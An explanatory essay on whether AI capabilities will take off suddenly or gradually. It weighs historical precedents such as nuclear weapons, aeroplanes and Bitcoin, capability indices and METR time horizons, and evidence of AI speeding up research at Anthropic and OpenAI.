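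Developers have an advantage that evolution lacked, which Ngo mentions in a footnote. An animal has to be competent at everything it needs to survive, so a half-finished ability may be worthless to it. People can fill in for whatever an AI cannot do, so an AI that is good at half a job can still earn money. Developers are therefore more likely to find and sell the intermediate stages. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff after writing the post.

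### Knowledge that builds up

Researchers who study culture offer another explanation of how humans became powerful. Humans copy one another well enough to keep what earlier generations discovered, and then add to it. No individual could invent a canoe, a bow or a smallpox vaccine from nothing. Other animals learn from one another too. Some chimpanzee groups crack nuts with stones and others don't, and the young pick up the habit by watching. But their techniques hardly improve over the generations.

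Slightly more reliable copying can greatly increase the number of techniques a group keeps. Suppose a group invents one technique in each generation, and every technique it already has survives into the next with probability *p*. Its stock settles at 1/(1 − *p*) techniques, the same formula as for a reactor below the critical point. That is two techniques if *p* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and twenty if it is 0.95. Ngo cites the increase from 90 to 95 per cent in describing work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, because it doubles how long a technique can be expected to last.

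Now suppose that old techniques help people invent new ones, so that every twenty techniques lead to one extra invention per generation. If *p* is 0.9, the stock still levels off, at twenty techniques. But if *p* is 0.96, it keeps growing, and after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, the group has about two million. These numbers are made up, but they show how a modest gain in copying could lead two species with nearly the same brains to accumulate very different numbers of techniques.

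Lewis and Laland (2012) built a fuller model, in which groups could invent, refine, combine and lose techniques. Small improvements in copying were enough for culture to start building up, with no major change to the brain. Refining and combining techniques mattered less, and how often individuals invented entirely new ones hardly mattered. This result comes from a model rather than a record of our ancestors, but it shows that a leap in individual intelligence isn't needed to explain the facts about apes and humans.

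Some of the difference must still lie in the individual brain, because chimpanzees surrounded by human culture do not absorb it. In the late 1940s two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Brains and culture may also have improved together, since children who learn well have more of an advantage in a group with more to learn.

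On this account, AI has already had any sudden gain that came from starting to keep knowledge. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models start with knowledge that took people thousands of generations to collect. Developers can also copy a trained model perfectly, whereas nearly everything an ape learns dies with it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues along these lines in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which traces the human jump to causes specific to evolution.

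But people also add to what they inherit, and Byrnes doubts that language models could do this for long on their own. If a later system could, and shared every discovery with all its copies, it would have something like a culture that loses nothing and whose generations last days. Cumulative culture would then be a reason to expect very rapid growth. It would be a weaker reason to expect a sudden jump, because people already preserve AI's useful results in papers and software and build on them. The system's own culture would start as an addition to this process, and might advance more slowly at first.

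### AI Impacts' search for jumps in technology

Technology offers many more cases than human evolution, which is only one. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, or sudden jumps, in 38 technological trends. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching for images of graphs with sudden rises, and kept those for which they could find data. Because this method favored trends with jumps, the results are something like an upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

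AI Impacts measured each jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had passed since the previous record. It counted anything more than ten years ahead of the trend as a discontinuity and anything at least 100 years ahead as a large one. It called a discontinuity "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

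AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) found at least one discontinuity in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, and a large, robust one in 12. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of one in any year, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress.

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was one of the ten. Until then the fastest way to send a message was by ship, which took over a week. For a message of 140 characters, the cable's gain in speed equalled 2,085 years of earlier progress. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks, and eight years passed before another one worked.

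The steamship *Great Eastern*, also from 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against an exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The jump in size also brought no jump in usefulness, since the ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

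That may be a common pattern. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) separates measures of how well a technology does its main job from measures of features that are merely good to have, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoothest where people are directly trying to make it. The support is weak, though, because Grace had only three measures of overall value, all hard to estimate, and left open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

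Another of the study's findings is more favorable to the idea of lasting change. In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it from about 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump is often the start of faster progress.

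### Bombs, aeroplanes and Bitcoin

The first nuclear weapons are the strongest precedent for the missing-gear view. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945 they became about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, somewhat more than Discover's figure of 6,000.

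AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply than ordinary bombs, though its estimates were very uncertain. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. The bomb greatly increased the destruction one aircraft could cause, but at first it made much less difference to what a whole air force could do. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers killed around as many people in one night in Tokyo as a single bomber killed at Hiroshima five months later.

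Grace notes several features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. The weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, they needed a critical mass of material, and governments spent far more on them than on earlier explosives. Also, by the time people understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending a fortune to build them. An undiscovered core of intelligence of the kind Byrnes describes would share that last feature, but ordinary improvements to language models would not, because companies have known about them and paid for them for years.

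The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 looks like a jump if we ask whether a powered machine can carry a person through the air under control. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brothers' earlier prototypes had no powered flight at all, rather than powered flight that was 80 per cent slower. But this measure goes from zero to one, so the first machine to succeed was bound to produce an infinite jump, as does the first scooter of a new brand.

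The results are different for speed. The Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged on record crossings by 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, and perhaps not ahead at all, since this compares a brief top speed with an average over thousands of miles. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. When an aeroplane had the range to cross, in 1919, it did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years on AI Impacts' measure. The airspeed record had no jump of more than ten years until 1956.

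A smooth trend in one quantity can cause a jump in another if a second requirement holds the other back for long enough. Anyone plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes before 1919 could have predicted the jump. An AI that improves steadily but is useless for some job until it is reliable enough to work alone could produce the same effect. The 1919 flight is a good precedent for AI arriving suddenly in a particular market, but a poor one for the idea that a single missing component causes the jump, because no one part made the flight possible.

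Yudkowsky's third example, Bitcoin, began in 2009. It had no close predecessor among currencies without a central operator, so by that measure it again went from zero to one. But e-gold, an earlier digital currency run by a company and backed with metal, was moving around $2 billion a year by the mid-2000s, before American prosecutors charged its operators. Measured by money sent through digital currencies outside the banks, Bitcoin spent its first years far below e-gold. In 2010 someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The total value of all bitcoins first passed $1 trillion in 2021, after 12 years of wild but visible growth.

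Christiano responded that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. Size matters here because his argument is about fields that already attract heavy investment, and hardly anyone was spending money on cryptocurrency in 2008. Bitcoin does show that a neglected idea can become enormous. It grew slowly enough for everyone to watch, but an AI might grow faster because it might not need to win over users one at a time, as a currency does.

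### Two early doublings of the world economy

AI Impacts also checked whether the world economy had ever failed a general form of Christiano's output-doubling test. Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, searched estimates of world output for any period in which it doubled in *n* years without first doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. If there were no such period, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented.

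Growth appears to have sped up suddenly twice, in the sense that output doubled before it had ever doubled within a period four times as long. The first time was around the beginning of farming, when output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC. No earlier doubling on record had happened within 24,000 years, and at the growth rate just before that, one would have taken about 45,000 years. The second was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The 300 years after 1300 don't qualify because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify either, because growth sped up in stages that were close enough together to count as gradual by this test.

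These precedents are weak. The estimates for prehistory depend heavily on guesses about population, and the estimates are so few that a gradual acceleration over several thousand years could look sudden. In May 2020, AI Impacts also added a note to the study warning that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong". The two cases do show that growth can change more sharply, relative to its previous pace, than Christiano expects, but not that it can do so within a human lifetime.

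### How much weight the comparisons deserve

Astral Codex Ten borrows the term "reference class tennis" for debates in which each side keeps answering one comparison with another. AI can be compared to the atomic bomb, the steam engine, or the step from apes to humans, and the choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion. The author was persuaded that the evolutionary comparison should not count for much.

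Human evolution should count as some evidence that AI could make a very large jump, because humans are the only known example of general intelligence at this level. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance that AI will make such a jump, and decides that the human case is twice as likely if such jumps happen than if they don't. The chance rises to 18 per cent. Someone who starts at 50 per cent goes to 67 per cent. A factor of two seems high, given how well cumulative culture explains the same facts.

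The record of inventions is evidence against sudden change, about as strong as the evidence for it from human evolution. A 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump each year is about 1 per cent over a decade, even for trends that researchers picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps. But AI Impacts counted only jumps worth more than ten years of progress, a threshold that suits slower fields such as cathedral building and shipbuilding better than computing. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a jump worth two or three years of progress could take everyone by surprise, and the study would not have recorded it.

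This evidence might reasonably move someone a little towards either view, but it does not justify confidence in either. People who were nearly certain that technology never jumps have more reason to reconsider, because 12 of the 38 trends contain a clear jump of a century or more. So do people who thought one dramatic invention settled the question, because the bomb, the aeroplane and Bitcoin each look sudden or gradual depending on the measure.

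## Whether AI capabilities have risen smoothly so far

Suppose an AI agent has to complete a task with 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task only about 0.5 per cent of the time, because 0.9 to the power 50 is about 0.005. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, its success rate rises to about 8 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to about 60 per cent. If developers improved reliability per step from 90 per cent by one percentage point a year, a customer who counted completed tasks would see very little change for five years and then a rapid rise.

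The developer and the customer would both be right about what they measured. Whether AI has improved smoothly can depend on the measure, so we have to choose one first.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Machine-learning researchers argued about this problem in 2022 and 2023. In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't. Emergent abilities listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing only a few examples. If abilities appear this way, developers cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do from tests of smaller ones.

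Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for exactly correct answers, so a model that got four digits of a sum right and one wrong scored the same as a model that wrote nonsense. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps mostly became smooth curves.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a pass mark can make a smoothly rising score look like a leap. It recommends that, before claiming an ability emerged suddenly, researchers use a continuous score where they can, vary the prompts and the difficulty of the tasks, and look inside the model for signs of progress that came before the visible jump.

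Some jumps remain after at least the first of these checks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their average error in predicting text rather than by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error fell to a certain threshold, and then they began to improve. The threshold was still there under continuous scoring, so a new ability can appear suddenly even while the average error follows a smooth scaling law.

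For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting conditions, then tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. The copies fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. To check that a pass mark had not caused this split, the researchers scored each copy by its largest error on any single piece of the correct answer, and the two groups remained. If larger models join the successful group more often, the average score over many copies can rise smoothly with model size even though each copy either learns the skill or doesn't. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once gets only one result, so luck may affect when an ability appears.

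*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's writing, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

These findings show that scoring doesn't explain every jump. But they concern particular skills, and often very small models. The question in the takeoff debate is whether the world's best system has ever jumped far ahead of the previous best in overall capability. Answering it requires a measure that covers many skills at once.

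### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test covers the years since GPT-4, because a test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each test is from models that took several of them, much as a school could compare pupils who sat different exams if enough pupils sat both. It arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distances between scores have meaning, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

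| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 167 |

Each of these models had the highest score when it came out. Astra's score is from Epoch's page on that model, and the others are from the data Epoch downloaded on 1 September 2026.

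The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch chose that date by finding where a bend in the line would best fit the scores of 17 record-setting models. With so few models, the bend could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024, and the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch did not check whether a smooth exponential curve would fit just as well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it acknowledged that a method designed to find one break may miss a more gradual acceleration.

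After the bend, the rate hardly changed for about two years. The best score rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year in both periods. When Epoch extended its trend line beyond June 2026, the line reached 165 on the day OpenAI began to release Astra, close to Astra's actual score.

Globaia estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year during this time. Steady gains from such rapidly growing inputs fit both the steady-dial view and the tipping-point view.

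### Reasoning models as a test case

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for an added component. Earlier language models usually began answering immediately. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length first, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This let o1 try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI released two early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

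In Epoch's September 2026 data, o1-preview scored 135.8, compared with 130.0 for the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gain of 5.8 points equals about eight months of progress at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year. The gain for o1-mini was 6.6 points, or nearly ten months. Subtracting the three months since the last record, as AI Impacts would, leaves o1-mini about seven months early. At the lower rate of 6 points a year that Epoch gives for models without reasoning, o1-mini came ten or eleven months early.

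The full version of o1 added another 6 points in December. Even if all the gains from June to December 2024 count as one step, the best score at the end was only 1 to 1.6 years ahead of the old trend. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and short of the two-year jump that Greenblatt gave a 10 per cent chance.

These figures depend on the index's units, but the time the older kind of model took to catch up depends only on the order of the scores. GPT-4.5, a model without this kind of reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025, passing o1-mini after five and a half months, though the error ranges of the two scores overlap. No model of the older kind reached the full o1's score before Epoch stopped counting the two kinds separately.

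OpenAI's rivals caught up quickly too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7, higher than either of OpenAI's first two reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 141.8 a month later, just below the full o1.

Reasoning models changed the rate of progress more than the level of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times as fast after it. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before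 reasoning models. AI Impacts noticed that jumps in other technologies also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

A new method therefore more than doubled the rate of progress. People who hold the missing-gear view can fairly cite this as evidence that methods matter. But no project gained a large lead over the rest, and the faster progress came through a series of slightly better models. Reasoning was also not quite a single component. Epoch points out that within the same few months, developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power while they answered.

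Some of the acceleration may have come from an overhang. If reinforcement learning used only a small share of developers' computing power at first, they could increase that share many times over without buying more computers. *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. The best scores published by November 2026 do not yet show a slowdown.

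### What the index could hide

Epoch's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have worked hardest. A system that was much better at running a company or founding a new science might not score much higher. Yudkowsky warned Christiano about this kind of blind spot in 2021.

The shape of the trend also depends on how Epoch builds the scale. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on one scale could be a curve on another. The post adds that models influence which tests people write, since a test that every model fails or passes is of little use. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds new results. GPT-4 had 126 points in the September data but 122 in the version Globaia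 charted in November 2026.

In the November edition, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 174 points. Epoch's September trend line gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent range from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 may therefore be about five months ahead of the trend, though the comparison is rough because the score and the trend line come from different editions. Globaia leaves open whether this is a one-off or the start of faster progress.

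The index also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. In November 2026 METR reported on an investigation in which Anthropic had shown it some of these models' scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the index. METR attributes most of the current speedup to AI's help with research.

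The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single step up, with the model Mythos, and no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. But the report covers only one company, and some of that company's progress was catching up. In Epoch's public data, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points between November 2025 and June 2026, while the best score of any company rose by 9.4. Globaia notes that adding other companies' models reduces METR's figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Progress has probably sped up again, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether this was a single jump or a lasting increase in the rate.

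### Leaps on single tests

Scores on individual tests have often risen far more abruptly than the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 5 per cent of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

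A smooth rise in the index is enough to produce this. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each test, showing the score it expects from a model at each level of the index. On some tests the curve is steep, so a small gain in general capability brings a large gain in the score. Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 were 12.5 points apart on the index. An S-shaped curve through their FrontierMath scores, 5 and 88 per cent, gives expected scores of 15, 38 and 68 per cent at three evenly spaced points between them. There were also models in between, such as GPT-5.5, which solved about 75 per cent.

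ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Over the same six months, the best index score rose from about 159 to 167, an increase only slightly above trend.

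OpenAI's model also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, but with a different harness, the program that shows a model the game and passes its moves back. This harness had features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context window. The foundation treats the 62.7 per cent from its standard harness as the figure to compare with earlier scores, because that harness is the same for every company's models. The difference between the 0.5 per cent from March and the 99.9 per cent combines an improvement in the models with an improvement in the software around them.

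Astra's two scores came from the same model playing the same games with different surrounding software, and the change in software removed nearly all of the remaining failures. This is a small, real example of one extra component making a large difference, although only on one test and for a model that could already play most of the games.

A robotics result from November 2026 looks more like a jump between models. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 and Astra 29.8. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model also improved on tasks Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for. On a programming test, the score rose less between the two versions, from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. An AI can therefore go from weak to fairly strong at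 one skill between versions while making ordinary progress at another.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. The agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it would succeed half the time.

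METR's first set of results, reproduced in Epoch's data, gives a horizon of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 5 minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By April 2026 the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours, and since 2023 the record has doubled about every 129 days.

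The arithmetic of the 50-step task helps explain why this measure rises more smoothly than a pass rate. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of finishing falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 7 steps when *p* is 90 per cent, 69 when it is 99 per cent and 693 when it is 99.9 per cent. Each time developers cut the error rate to a tenth, the horizon becomes about ten times as long, so it grows exponentially if they make these cuts at regular intervals. This is only a rough model, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes and the steps of real tasks vary in difficulty.

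The horizons contain no large jump between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. In METR's original results for that period, each new record was at most about 2.2 times the previous one. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, barely stands out. Its horizon was 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning reached 30 minutes the following month.

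The measure became much less informative in 2026 because METR ran short of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. If the agent succeeds at almost all of them, the estimate depends on the few longest tasks and on the shape of the curve METR fits to the results. This was already a problem with Claude Opus 4.5, which was originally estimated at just under five hours, with a range from less than two hours to more than twenty.

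METR regards time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent suddenly reached a horizon of 100 hours, METR might be able to say only that it was above 16, and a slowdown would be just as hard to detect. Results can also be delayed because METR does not test every model and may take time to publish, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

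### Evidence about a component nobody has found

Someone who holds the missing-gear view can expect smooth progress until the day a developer finds the component. The record so far is therefore better evidence about how often such discoveries happen than about whether one is possible. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, a little under four years, the index shows no single jump worth two years of progress. If such jumps had a 50 per cent chance of happening in any year, there would be only about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in that time, so the record is good evidence against frequent jumps. It is very weak evidence against rare ones, because if jumps had a 10 per cent chance each year, the chance of seeing none would be 68 per cent.

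The record so far is more directly relevant to additions to language models. Developers have already added one important component, reasoning. Capabilities jumped modestly, progress sped up, and rivals quickly copied the addition. Adding memory or continual learning might have similar effects, though one example isn't enough to establish a rule.

The record is much less relevant to Byrnes's prediction, because brain-like AI would not appear in the index until someone had a version that could take the tests. The scores also cannot show whether a poor version would come first, as Greenblatt expects.

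Smooth progress does not guarantee good forecasts either. Someone who extended the old trend of 8.3 points a year from June 2024 would have expected a best score of about 148 in September 2026. The actual best score was about 167, more than two years ahead of that forecast, even though no single model had added a full year's progress at the old rate.

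## Whether AI is yet speeding up its own development

AI companies now use AI for much of their research, and the figures they publish about it are easy to misread. The figures concern three different quantities: AI's share of the work, how much AI speeds up research as a whole, and the feedback, meaning how much each improvement in AI adds to that speed-up.

Suppose a research team works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them writing 1,000 lines of code. The rest goes on reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. The team then gets an AI agent and starts producing 5,000 lines a week, of which the AI writes 4,500. Only 1,000 of those 5,000 lines do what the old code did. The other 4,000 are for charts, extra tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes three hours, so the research that used to take 40 hours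 now takes 33.

AI now writes 90 per cent of this team's code, and the team produces five times as much code as before, but its research work goes only 21 per cent faster. Progress may speed up even less, because experiments also need computing power. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, a 21 per cent gain in labour with the same computing power speeds up progress by 10 per cent.

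A feedback loop needs the speed-up to grow as the models improve, for example from 21 per cent to 30 and then to 45. If every later model instead made the team the same 21 per cent faster than it would be without AI, research would move to a slightly higher pace and stay there.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point about real companies. It guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 per cent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

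### Anthropic's code and what its staff report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best-known figure, which is that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its shared code base in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80 per cent a cautious figure because it cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and people did not write all of the remainder by hand. Its managers have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

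The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a wider METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

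People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about how much AI helps now, but it is a good reason not to rely on polls that ask people how much faster AI makes them. METR later had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools because many developers no longer wanted to do the tasks without AI.

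Faster coding has also moved the delay to other parts of the work. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it, and its staff have more ideas and half-finished projects than they can pursue. An AI reviewer reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found about a third of the bugs that later caused failures on the company's website. This will ease the pressure on human reviewers somewhat but leave them with the bugs that are hardest to find.

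### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

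The index measures how closely people direct the work, not how fast it goes. A pass mark can also make a gradual improvement look sudden, as it does on other tests. If most tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest gain in reliability would have been enough to move many of them into AL4. Anthropic calls the index a prototype, and used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

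Tests with a fixed goal show more directly what Claude can do. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude has also carried out a whole research project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

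Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, since Anthropic chose those 129 moments because a person had gone wrong.

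### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, but the company did not think AI had doubled its overall rate of progress. It estimated that doubling the rate in this way would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author thinks overall progress would double once AI made researchers work about five times as fast, and gives the estimate of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as about eight times. By either estimate, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling its pace.

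Much of this disagreement may be about computing power. If progress is the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, 40 times the labour makes progress 1.95 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. If progress is the square root of their product, five times the labour makes it 2.2 times as fast, which is close to Redwood's. Anthropic's estimate is more plausible if extra researchers would mostly wait for chips, and Redwood's if they would find ways around the shortage.

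Anthropic's estimate fits badly with METR's November finding that the company's models had been improving almost twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. Nobody at Anthropic had reported a 40-fold gain in productivity. So either doubling the rate of progress takes less help from AI than Anthropic thought, or METR has credited AI with gains that came from something else, such as more computing power. Uncertainty about Anthropic's earlier pace makes it hard to say which.

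### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements.

OpenAI's researchers use agents a great deal. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. For every eight hours that someone in the research organisation worked, agents ran for a total of about 25 hours. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. But these figures measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours finding an improvement.

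The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any earlier month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

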